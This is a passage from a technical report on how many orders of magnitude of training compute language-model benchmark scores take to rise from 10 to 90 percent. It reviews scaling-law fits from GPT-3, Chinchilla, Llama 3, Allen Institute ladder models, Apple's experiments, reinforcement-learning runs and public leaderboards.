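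Readers asked how much this reduced the compute needed to reach the milestones. One overlaid the two sets of curves and guessed that 10²⁵ FLOP would now be enough for what had seemed to need 10²⁷. Finnveden objected that the losses were not comparable, because the two teams had measured them on different text, tokenized differently.

*PaLM-2 & GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2023) took each GPT-3 model's loss, calculated the smallest model and dataset that would reach it under Kaplan's scaling law, and put those two numbers into the Chinchilla formula. The average sigmoid, fitted to the same GPT-3 and PaLM scores as before, then reached 90 percent at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1.3 OOMs below the earlier estimate of 10²⁸.

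Measured from GPT-3 as before, the upper half of the rise now spans 3.2 OOMs from GPT-3's actual compute, or 3.7 from the roughly 10²³ FLOP needed to match its loss under the Chinchilla formula. The average curve is therefore also narrower, at 6 to 7 OOMs wide, down from 9 to 11.

The scaling law determines how much compute a given drop in loss requires. Suppose a benchmark goes from 10 to 90 percent of its rise while the reducible loss, the part above the floor, falls to a sixth of its starting value. If reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), the width is log₁₀(6)/γ, or about 0.78/γ, OOMs. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists two sets of constants for the Chinchilla law. The original constants imply γ = 0.155 and a width of 5.0 OOMs, while corrected constants from the research group Epoch AI imply γ = 0.178 and a width of 4.4 OOMs. Kaplan's exponent of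 0.057 is not directly comparable, because it applies to the whole loss and assumes no floor.

Pearce and Song also explain much of the disagreement between the two laws. Kaplan and colleagues studied mostly small models and left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's procedure to data simulated from the Chinchilla formula, they got an exponent for model size of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

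Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reached the Chinchilla result by experiment. They reproduced Kaplan's finding, then corrected three faults in turn: they counted the compute of the model's final layer, shortened the warm-up phase at the start of training, and tuned the training settings to each model's size. The last two changes cut the loss substantially for small models but barely for larger ones. If the smaller GPT-3 models had the same two faults, part of the improvement across the series came from the faults having less effect on larger models, and the widths in the table are too narrow.

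The Chinchilla formula adds one term for model size to another for data, as if the two did not interact. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) found that this misjudges loss by up to several percent when size and data are badly out of balance. This affects the smallest and largest models in the GPT-3 series, which are both far from the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla law recommends. An error of 3 percent in GPT-3's predicted loss would be about a fifth of its reducible loss, enough to shift the model by half an OOM of compute.

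### PaLM-2 and GPT-4

In the 2023 update, Finnveden also checked two new models whose developers had not disclosed their training compute. For PaLM-2, he used a press leak about its size and data, which gave a range of 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its average score was close to the trend at either end of that range, so the check was not very demanding. For GPT-4, he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 64 times GPT-3's compute, or 1.8 OOMs more.

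The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gave results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks being tracked. The chance-corrected scores below assume a maximum of 100 percent.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3, chance-corrected | GPT-4, chance-corrected | Finnveden's verdict on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 51.5 | 96.3 | 0.35 | 0.95 | Above trend |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 95.3 | 0.72 | 0.94 | On trend |
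| WinoGrande | 77.7 | 87.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | Below trend |
| DROP | 36.5 | 80.9 | 0.37 | 0.81 | Below trend |
| Average | | | 0.50 | 0.86 | On trend |

WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Finnveden had expected GPT-4 to beat the trend slightly, because of better algorithms and additional training after the main run, so he took the average as a sign of slightly slow progress.

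The verdict on a single benchmark can depend on which models the curve is fitted to and on how the test is given. Finnveden's curves included PaLM, which had already done much better than GPT-3 on DROP. A curve fitted only to the eight GPT-3 models would have predicted a score of about 60, which would put GPT-4 far above trend. On ARC, GPT-4 saw all the options together and picked a letter, whereas the GPT-3 evaluation compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer. Some of the gain on ARC may therefore come from the change in format rather than from compute.

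When a reader suggested that a score of 95 percent was less than 2 OOMs away, he answered that the GPT-4 graph covered too few benchmarks to judge by. He preferred the graph based on GPT-3 and PaLM, and read from it that 90 percent was about 1 OOM away and 95 percent about 3. These are round numbers; on a logistic curve 7 OOMs wide that reaches 90 percent at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the distances from GPT-4 would be 1.4 and 2.6 OOMs.

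### The last few points

GPT-4 came within 5 points of a perfect score on two of the four benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, after 1.8 OOMs of additional compute. In 2020, Finnveden had expected near-optimal scores to take at least 3 OOMs and probably 5 or 6. Comparing raw compute makes his forecast look worse than it was, because GPT-4 also benefited from better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that algorithms had improved rapidly, although growth in compute contributed even more to performance. Finnveden's own allowance for software would suggest crediting GPT-4 with one extra OOM, which brings the total to 2.8, close to his minimum but well below his central estimate.

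The remaining errors disappeared at very different rates across the benchmarks. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the error rate fell from 14.8 to 3.7 percent on ARC and from 14.5 to 4.7 percent on HellaSwag, but only from 18.4 to 12.5 percent on WinoGrande. GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as PaLM but scored only 2.4 points above PaLM's 85.1 percent on WinoGrande, with the same number of examples in the prompt. A logistic curve 7 OOMs wide would have predicted a gain of about 5 points. The sigmoids therefore underestimated progress on the last points of ARC, were about right on HellaSwag, and overestimated progress on WinoGrande, at least up to 2023.

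Comparisons of leading models now use harder benchmarks than these. Finnveden had already noted in 2022 that almost-solved benchmarks provide little information, and expected MMLU and BIG-Bench to be more useful. Slow progress near the maximum score on an old benchmark may also reflect faulty questions as much as the models' limitations.

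## Designed training series: the same recipe at different scales

A designed series is a set of models that one team trains for comparison, changing the scale but keeping the architecture, the mix of training data and the test procedure the same. Differences in score therefore come from scale rather than from cleaner data or a newer architecture. The GPT-3 models came close to this, but all eight trained on the same amount of text, whereas in most later series larger models also train on more text.

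Compute is expensive, so most series stop well before scores level off, and researchers use them mainly to forecast the scores of larger models. The accuracy of those forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust the fitted curves beyond the data.

### Predicting the score in two steps

Meta made a forecast of this kind for Llama 3, its 2024 family of language models. It trained small models with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, then predicted how the largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would do on ARC Challenge. To do this, it first used a law relating compute to the likelihood a model gives to the right answer, then a sigmoid relating that likelihood to accuracy. Using two steps helps because the likelihood improves steadily even in models too small to beat random guessing.

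The forecast reached about 3.6 OOMs beyond the small models and was only slightly too low. But Meta also used its older and larger Llama 2 models to fit the sigmoid, so it did not extrapolate the top of the curve from small models alone. The forecast also covered only one benchmark, as *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* points out.

That work, from the Allen Institute for AI, applied the two-step method to eight benchmarks. The team trained 16 "ladder" models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, training each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the amount of text that the Chinchilla law recommends. They used these models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All the ladder models together used less than 1 percent of the compute of the two larger models. The 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times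 the compute of the largest ladder model, or 2.3 OOMs more.

For the first step, the team fitted the loss on the right answer to A/N^α + B/D^β + E, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that remains at any scale. For the second, they fitted a sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints. The errors below are for the 13-billion-parameter model, as a percentage of the actual value.

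| Benchmark | Task | Error in loss | Error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | Choose what happens next | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Social IQa | Reasoning about social situations | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense questions | 18.5 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| ARC-Easy | School science, easier set | 16.0 | 11.4 |
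| ARC Challenge | School science, harder set | 9.4 | 17.5 |

The average error was 4.2 percentage points. On OpenBookQA the predicted loss was almost exact, so most of the error came from the sigmoid. On CommonsenseQA the predicted loss was badly off, but this had little effect on the predicted accuracy.

On both ARC sets, the forecasts overestimated loss and underestimated accuracy. The larger models improved faster than forecast from the ladder, so a width calculated from the ladder alone would have been too large. Meta also slightly underestimated accuracy on ARC Challenge.

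The team also tried replacing the loss on the right answer with the loss on ordinary web text. This cut the prediction error on ARC-Easy from 11.4 to 1.9 percent but raised it on MMLU from 0.7 to 5.0 percent. They found that large variation in a small model's loss over its last ten checkpoints can warn of an unreliable forecast. Across tasks, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in predicted accuracy. They had already left BoolQ and WinoGrande out of the main set because both were noisy.

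The results also depend on the question format. The team scored the ladder models on the likelihood of each option's text, so the models never had to pick a letter. Models that must choose between A, B, C and D stay near chance until they have several billion parameters. In that format, the same questions would produce a curve that rises later and probably more steeply.

### Fitting the score directly to compute

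In December 2025, researchers at Apple dropped the intermediate step. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits the chance-corrected score Q to training compute C with the lopsided curve described earlier:

−ln Q = A / C^α

OpenAI had used a similar power law to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

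The Apple team ran 130 training experiments, using models with up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens. The training data were 75 percent web text, 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematics. In the main series, every model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The team fitted the curve to the scores of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They left out scores less than 5 points above chance because those were too noisy.

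The table gives the average error of these predictions in percentage points. The last three columns use curves the team later fitted to all the models, including the largest. The final column gives the chance-corrected score on the curve at 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, the largest model's training compute.

| Benchmark | Task | Error | α | Width in OOMs | Score at largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 5.6 | 0.37 | 3.6 | 0.62 |
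| HellaSwag | Choose what happens next | 3.0 | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.81 |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 0.5 | 0.27 | 5.0 | 0.93 |
| WinoGrande | Identify what a pronoun refers to | 1.2 | 0.23 | 5.9 | 0.54 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 2.6 | 0.21 | 6.5 | 0.49 |
| ARC Challenge | School science, harder set | 0.7 | 0.19 | 7.2 | 0.44 |
| ARC-Easy | School science, easier set | 1.9 | 0.18 | 7.3 | 0.71 |
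| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 2.6 | 0.18 | 7.4 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 1.7 | 0.18 | 7.6 | 0.42 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 1.5 | 0.15 | 8.7 | 0.66 |
| LBPP | Write harder programs | 1.5 | 0.14 | 9.7 | 0.13 |
| WebQS | Short factual questions | 1.7 | 0.13 | 10.4 | 0.27 |

The widths are 1.34/α. The published table of coefficients seems to be mislabelled, so finding α takes some interpretation. As labelled, the table implies a perfect score for every model. If the column headed A instead holds exp(−α) and the column headed alpha holds ln A, the coefficients give scores close to those the team measured.

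A second fit supports this reading. The team fitted −ln Q to A/N^α + B/D^β, using models with different ratios of tokens to parameters. When model size N and data D grow in proportion, each grows as the square root of compute, so the exponent for compute should lie between α/2 and β/2. It does on eleven of the twelve benchmarks, and on ARC-Easy it falls outside that range by only 0.004.

The median width is 7.2 OOMs, but the models span only 4.1, and no benchmark goes from 10 to 90 percent within that range. SciQ is the only one whose curve passes 90 percent, and it starts above 40 percent with the smallest models. The widths therefore depend heavily on the formula. Between 10 and 50 percent, where there is more data, the lopsided curve takes 0.52/α OOMs. A symmetric logistic curve with the same lower half would have a total width of 1.04/α, which would lower the median to 5.6 OOMs.

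The ceiling adds more uncertainty. When the team let the ceiling vary, it stayed at 1 for seven benchmarks but dropped to 0.90 for PIQA, 0.91 for HellaSwag and 0.95 for LAMBADA. The prediction error fell from 1.5 to 0.2 points on PIQA and from 3.0 to 0.8 on HellaSwag. Lower ceilings would make these curves narrower. The ceiling estimates for WinoGrande (0.78) and WebQS (0.51) are probably wrong, as the team acknowledges, because the models used for the fit were still far from a perfect score.

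The one-break formula from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* had an average error of only 2.5 points in short-range forecasts, but its fits reveal little about the rest of the curve. On eleven benchmarks, the fitted break came at 7 to 26 times the compute of the largest model. The GSM8K curve levels off at 152 percent, which is impossible, and the TriviaQA curve at 51 percent, although GPT-3 had scored 71 percent in 2020 with about eight times the compute of Apple's largest model.

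Three of the benchmarks also have width estimates from the GPT-3 series. Converted to logistic curves, the Apple widths are 5.0 OOMs for TriviaQA, 5.7 for LAMBADA and 3.6 for HellaSwag, compared with 4.0, 4.5 and 4.7 for GPT-3. The Apple widths are therefore about 1 OOM larger for TriviaQA and LAMBADA, and about 1 OOM smaller for HellaSwag.

Some of that may come from the training data. The Apple team trained a second series on C4, a collection of web text without the added code and mathematics. Those models did no better than chance on the code and mathematics benchmarks, so their scores did not rise over the same range of compute. GSM8K's narrow width in the main series therefore applies to a recipe in which a tenth of the training text was mathematics.

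The number of attempts also changes the width of the rise. On HumanEval, the team counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. Extra attempts lowered −ln Q faster for the models with more training compute. A larger k therefore gives compute a larger exponent in the fitted formula, which makes the rise narrower.

Apple and the Allen Institute reached opposite conclusions about whether to predict the score directly, perhaps because the Allen Institute extrapolated much further. In a separate comparison by the Apple team, the direct curve was off by an average of 1.5 points and the two-step method with a sigmoid by 4.7. The team attributes the larger error to first-step errors that the second step amplifies. When the Allen Institute predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step, the average errors were more than 30 points, but it was predicting models with about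 80 and 200 times the compute of its largest ladder model, a much longer extrapolation than Apple's.

### Benchmarks without a predictable trend

Lourie and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found a close linear fit in only 39 percent of cases, and they report that apparently harmless changes to an experiment can completely change the trend.

Their figure probably understates how many benchmarks are predictable, because they tested for a linear relationship and a benchmark can fail that test while following a smooth S-curve. But benchmarks on which scores fall with scale or show no trend don't fit an S-curve either.

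The successful forecasts were made under favourable conditions. The Allen Institute left out two noisy benchmarks, and Apple left out scores near chance. Apple also found that each benchmark has a minimum amount of compute below which extrapolation is unreliable.

Apple's results on MMLU show that an average can hide subjects that don't follow the overall trend. Apple measured how well the score on each subject predicted the overall score across its models. Sociology explained 99 percent of the variation, global facts 24 percent, and professional law none. A width for MMLU as a whole would not describe professional law, at least for models of this size.

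So the widths of 4 to 10 OOMs apply only to benchmarks with a clear trend. The others have no stable curve from which to measure a width.

### Reinforcement-learning compute

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model already trained on text, so researchers plot its compute on a separate axis. An increase of one OOM on that axis may add little to total training compute. Khatri and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose reinforcement learning took 3.75 percent as much compute as its earlier training. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised the total by only a third, or 0.12 OOMs.

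Khatri and colleagues fit the success rate R with a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at the midpoint, and B sets the steepness. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the rise takes 81^(1/B) times the compute, so the width is 1.91/B orders of magnitude.

This rise starts wherever the earlier training left the model and ends at the ceiling of one training method, rather than running from random guessing to a near-perfect score. Khatri and colleagues raised that ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Other choices mainly changed B. For example, a set-up that left fewer processors idle made the rise steeper but barely moved the ceiling.

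They also used the first half of their 100,000-hour run to forecast the second half. The forecast was close, but it covered only a doubling of compute, or 0.3 OOMs. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and predicted up to 45,000, or 0.45 OOMs. The pretraining forecasts above extrapolated much further.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, from October 2026, gives values of B for individual benchmarks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and coding problems. They fitted the sigmoid to the first 200 training steps, measuring compute once in hours of processor time and once in steps.

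| Training problems | Benchmark | B (hours) | Width (hours) | Width (steps) | Ceiling (hours) | Ceiling (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 0.54 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 1.23 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 36 | 38 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 1.71 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 26 | 26 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 0.39 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics | ACPBench | 1.69 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 69 | 72 |
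| Mathematics and code | MATH500 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 90 | 91 |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 | 1.56 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 47 | 46 |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2025 | 0.96 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 36 | 36 |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench | 0.59 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 49 | 38 |
| Mathematics and code | ACPBench | 1.19 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 76 | 74 |

The widths are in OOMs and the ceilings in percent. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming and ACPBench tests planning.

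Most of the widths in hours are between 1 and 2 OOMs, but the data barely constrain the larger ones. Where the fitted ceiling is 100 percent, the fit reached the highest value the team allowed. For LiveCodeBench after training on mathematics alone, the fitted midpoint is more than a million hours, far beyond the data.

Widths are smaller when measured in steps, because the model's answers grow longer during training and later steps take more time. This doesn't explain the whole difference, since it would shrink every width by about the same factor, and the factor ranges from 1.3 to 2.4. For LiveCodeBench after training on both kinds of problem, switching the unit to steps lowers the ceiling from 49 to 38 percent and the width from 3.2 to 1.3 OOMs, although the scores are the same.

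Some of these rises also depend on allowing only one attempt per problem. On AIME 2024, training on mathematics raised a model's one-attempt success rate from 16 to 33 percent. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained one solved 25.

The Berkeley team's straight line in log compute fits these 200 steps about as well as the sigmoid does. A straight line has no ceiling, and so no point at which 90 percent of the rise is complete, so the data do not determine the width.

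This follows from the slope of the sigmoid. Per unit of ln C, the success rate rises by (A − R₀) × B × p(1 − p), where p is the completed share of the rise, so a small B with a high ceiling can look much like a large B with a low one. If a model has gained 10 percentage points so far and is gaining 17 points per OOM, both numbers fit a curve with a total gain of 20 points and a B of 1.5, or one with a total gain of 40 points and a B of 1. The widths of these curves are 1.3 and 1.9 OOMs. Only their curvature distinguishes them, and noise hides it over a short range of compute.

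The team then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run on mathematics and code began to level off on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench, as the sigmoid had predicted.

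## Released models: fits across many developers and years

Public leaderboards list thousands of released models, which together span a wider range of training compute than most designed series. But these models also differ in architecture, training data, fine-tuning and age, so a curve fitted to their scores reflects those differences as well as compute.

### Pooling models from different developers

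Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) pooled BIG-Bench and MMLU scores for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Much as Finnveden had done, Epoch used a scaling law to convert each model's size and amount of training data into the least compute that could reach the same loss, then fitted a sigmoid to scores against this "scaled compute". The adjustment accounts for models that are too large or too small for their training text, but not for cleaner data or better architectures.

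To test the method, Epoch hid the models with the most compute and predicted their scores from the rest. Predictions one order of magnitude (OOM) of compute ahead missed the overall benchmark scores by an average of 6 percentage points. On a logistic curve 4 to 7 OOMs wide that rises from 0 to 100 percent, 6 points correspond to 0.2 to 0.4 OOMs at the steepest part but 0.6 to 1.1 OOMs near 90 percent. A small error in the predicted score can therefore mean a large error in the estimated compute needed to nearly solve a benchmark.

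Errors grew as forecasts extrapolated further, and forecasts based only on weak models did badly because the steep part of the rise had not yet begun. Single tasks varied much more than the averages. Epoch could predict over half of them with less than 10 percent error, but its errors on some were large, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Its 2023 extrapolation gave a central estimate of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute for average BIG-Bench performance to pass 80 percent, which Epoch took as human level. It gave a 90 percent chance of this happening by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly an order of magnitude higher, even though the forecast was for an average over many tasks.

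Ruan and colleagues let the relation between training compute and ability differ between model families. Across 77 base models from 21 families, one measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. Ability rose by 0.52 units per OOM of compute in Meta's Llama-2 family, but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family. On a benchmark that depended only on this ability, going from low to near-saturated scores would therefore take four times as many OOMs of compute in OPT as in Llama-2. On the fitted lines, an OPT model trained with 10²³ FLOP has about the same ability as a Llama-2 model trained with 3 × 10²² FLOP, though this comparison extends the Llama-2 line below the compute used for that family's smallest model.

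### The best scores at each level of compute

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what score a developer can expect from a base model with a given amount of pretraining compute, after fine-tuning it with current methods. Most of their data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They fitted their sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores because an average would include many poorly fine-tuned models. The fit weights a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models. The curve's floor and ceiling can each take any value between 0 and 100 percent.

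Zhang and colleagues avoided the single best score because it may be a fluke or inflated. One fine-tuned version of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The next best model built on the same base scored 36 percent. They did not investigate the cause, but mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked test questions as possibilities.

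An unsigned reanalysis of their data checks one of the paper's claims on each page and uses that claim as the page's title. *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy on MATH* reproduces all six published scores to within 0.05 percentage points and also fits a curve for the median model. The table shows both curves at 10²⁴ FLOP, as percentages not corrected for chance.

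| Benchmark | Task | 98th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow precise instructions | 82.8 | 53.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve varied reasoning problems | 70.0 | 55.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder exam questions | 56.3 | 40.8 |
| MATH Level 5 | Solve the hardest problems in MATH | 53.9 | 20.6 |
| MuSR | Reason through long stories | 53.5 | 42.0 |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 42.4 | 31.5 |

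GPQA has four options per question, so a score of 42.4 percent becomes 0.23 after correcting for chance. MMLU-Pro usually has ten options, so a score of 56.3 percent becomes 0.51.

At the same pretraining compute, the top models score 11 to 33 points above the median. These gaps are large compared with the gains from extra compute. The published curve for BIG-Bench Hard rises by at most 9 points per order of magnitude of compute, so the 15-point gap on that benchmark corresponds to at least 1.6 orders of magnitude.

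The number of models also overstates the amount of evidence about compute. Fine-tuned models count as having the same compute as their base model, and most of the leaderboard's entries derive from a few dozen base models. Versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 alone account for 633 entries, which show how much fine-tuning can change a score but all have the same compute value.

### How stable the curves are

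To see whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and checked it against models from the next. If the curve still holds, about 2 percent of the newer models should beat it. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share that beat it stayed within 2 percentage points of that figure.

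That test is weaker than it looks because it can fail only when too many newer models beat the curve. If none did, the share would be 0 percent, which is still within 2 points of the target. According to *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR, the MATH*, another page of the reanalysis, only 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the newer models beat the curve on the four stable benchmarks. A leaderboard filling up with mediocre models would produce the same result. Each comparison also covers only the next three months.

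In a longer, more convincing check, Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 additional models, some released as late as March 2026. The leaderboard curves still roughly matched the best scores on every benchmark except MATH Level 5.

On MATH Level 5, 4.8 percent of newer models beat the previous period's curve, and the share was above target in all three comparisons. The improvement came mainly from high-compute models. On IFEval, the share was 2.6 percent, also above target, but this was due to the first comparison.

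By the third period of the older version of the leaderboard, extra compute brought little or no improvement in the best scores on five of its six benchmarks, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Only MMLU's best scores still rose clearly with compute. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other tests were too old or that training data contained their questions. A curve fitted to data from this period would be nearly flat, although the same benchmarks had once separated weak models from strong ones.

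### The width the data allow

Zhang and colleagues report attainable scores but not the slopes or ceilings behind them. The reanalysis page *Capability boundaries are estimated via smoothed pinball-loss quantile regression at quantile τ=0.98* gives slopes for BIG-Bench Hard, but they vary greatly with a technical setting.

When fitting each curve, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty of λb² to the error, where b is the slope and λ is a weight they set to 0.001. Researchers often use such penalties to keep a fit numerically stable, but this one also makes the fitted curve much shallower. Without it, the fitted slope is 1.759. A slope that steep would add a penalty of 0.0031, about three-quarters of the average fitting error of 0.0041.

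The table lists a width of 4.39/b for each slope b. The data run from about 2.6 × 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4.6 orders of magnitude. The fourth column shows the largest share of the rise that could fit inside that range, which would require the midpoint to be at the range's center. The last column shows how much the setting changes the fitted score at 10²⁴ FLOP on the one of the six benchmarks where the change is largest.

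| Penalty weight λ | Slope b | Width in OOMs | Largest share of rise within the data | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.759 | 2.5 | 97% | 2.4 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.631 | 7.0 | 62% | 1.2 points |
| 0.001 (published) | 0.366 | 12.0 | 40% | none |
| 0.01 | 0.227 | 19.3 | 26% | 0.6 points |

The curve's width can range from 2.5 to 19 orders of magnitude while the score at 10²⁴ FLOP barely changes, because the floor and ceiling are free parameters. A short, steep curve can therefore pass close to the same scores as the middle of a long, shallow one.

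The unpenalised estimate of 2.5 OOMs fits the data most closely, but it isn't necessarily right, because an unpenalised fit to the top few percent of models is sensitive to a handful of entries. Forecasts don't settle which penalty to use, because Zhang and colleagues found that predictions for later models were about equally good over a wide range of penalties. The paper's formula would imply a curve close to the unpenalised one, since it adds the penalty to the total error of all 3,663 models. The published code instead adds the penalty to the average error, which makes it 3,663 times as strong.

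The evidence for an S-shape is also modest. On models from the next period, the sigmoid's error was 21 percent lower than a flat line's, which ignored compute, but only 1 percent lower than that of a step function with one constant score for each range of compute. It was about the same as the error of a more flexible rising curve. The six curves are useful for estimating what a developer can achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP, but they provide very little evidence about how many OOMs of compute a benchmark takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its rise.

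### Why progress over time is not progress over compute

Newer models are usually trained with more compute than older ones, and with better methods. Suppose a benchmark's curve is 4 OOMs wide for models trained with the same methods. Each year, the leading developers use half an OOM more compute, and better methods have the effect of another half. Two years of progress then add 1 OOM of training compute but have the effect of 2. The leading models' scores, plotted against training compute, would therefore form a curve that looks only 2 OOMs wide.

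In general, the apparent width is the true width multiplied by training compute's share of the total growth in effective compute. Small, recent models have the opposite effect on a pooled curve, flattening it by adding high scores at the low-compute end.

Fine-tuning and other post-training account for some of the change. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were close to the best fine-tuned ones on MMLU-Pro, but far behind them on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Their compute axis counts only pretraining, so any improvement from post-training appears to require no extra compute.

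They also estimated the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of their data. At this fixed size, the estimate rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5 and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise may come from training on more text, which increases compute even when model size stays the same.

Developers seem to have improved at mathematics in particular, and not just at using compute in general. If every FLOP had become worth more by the same factor on all benchmarks, the ratio between two benchmarks' gains over time would match the ratio between their responses to scale. In the 13-billion-parameter estimates, the log-odds rose 3.4 times as much on MATH as on MMLU-Pro, but the effect of model size at the end of the period was only 1.6 times as large on MATH. Correcting MMLU-Pro for chance brings the two ratios to about 2.3 and 1.5, which still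 do not match. The comparison is rough, because the estimated effect of size itself changed over the period.

How people run a model also affects its score. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved about 33 percent with a simple program that let it run commands and edit files. The best public system using the same model solved 62.2 percent, with no difference in training compute.

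Reasoning models can also score higher by writing out a long chain of thought before answering. Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer chains productively, with a smaller improvement at a fixed length. If so, much of the compute behind a higher score is used when the model answers questions, and training compute figures don't include it.

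Developers can also train on problems that resemble a benchmark's questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this, or of leaked questions, on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. If scores on two benchmarks both follow logistic curves in compute, the log-odds on one should be a linear function of the log-odds on the other. They therefore predicted AIME scores from scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems, and checked whether models released after the 2025 competition did better than expected. Those models did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15, from 90 models). The check would also miss any training that raised scores on both benchmarks, as general practice on competition mathematics could.

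A model's release date can predict its scores better than its training compute does, because the date reflects both compute and better methods. For the same reason, it can't separate their effects. Pimpale and colleagues compared the two predictors on 38 models. Across all models, compute was better, with a typical error of 10 percentage points against 15 for the date. For the leading models, the best method used the release date to predict general ability, then used that to predict the score. Its typical error was 8 points, compared with 11 when the same method started from compute.

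Separating them requires models of different sizes from the same period. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development? (2026)* does this with MMLU-Pro scores from late 2022 onwards. It estimates the effect of compute alongside separate effects for the period, the developer and the model, then expresses each as the multiple of compute that would make the same difference. On a logistic curve, if models from a later period have log-odds higher by δ at the same compute, the improvement is worth δ/b OOMs of compute.

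The result depends heavily on the slope b. With the published slope for BIG-Bench Hard instead of the unpenalised one, the same improvement would be worth 4.8 times as many OOMs. Uncertainty about the width of a curve therefore creates equal uncertainty about how much effective compute a few years of better methods are worth on that benchmark.

### ARC-AGI-2: from 3 to 96 percent in 18 months

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this result from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

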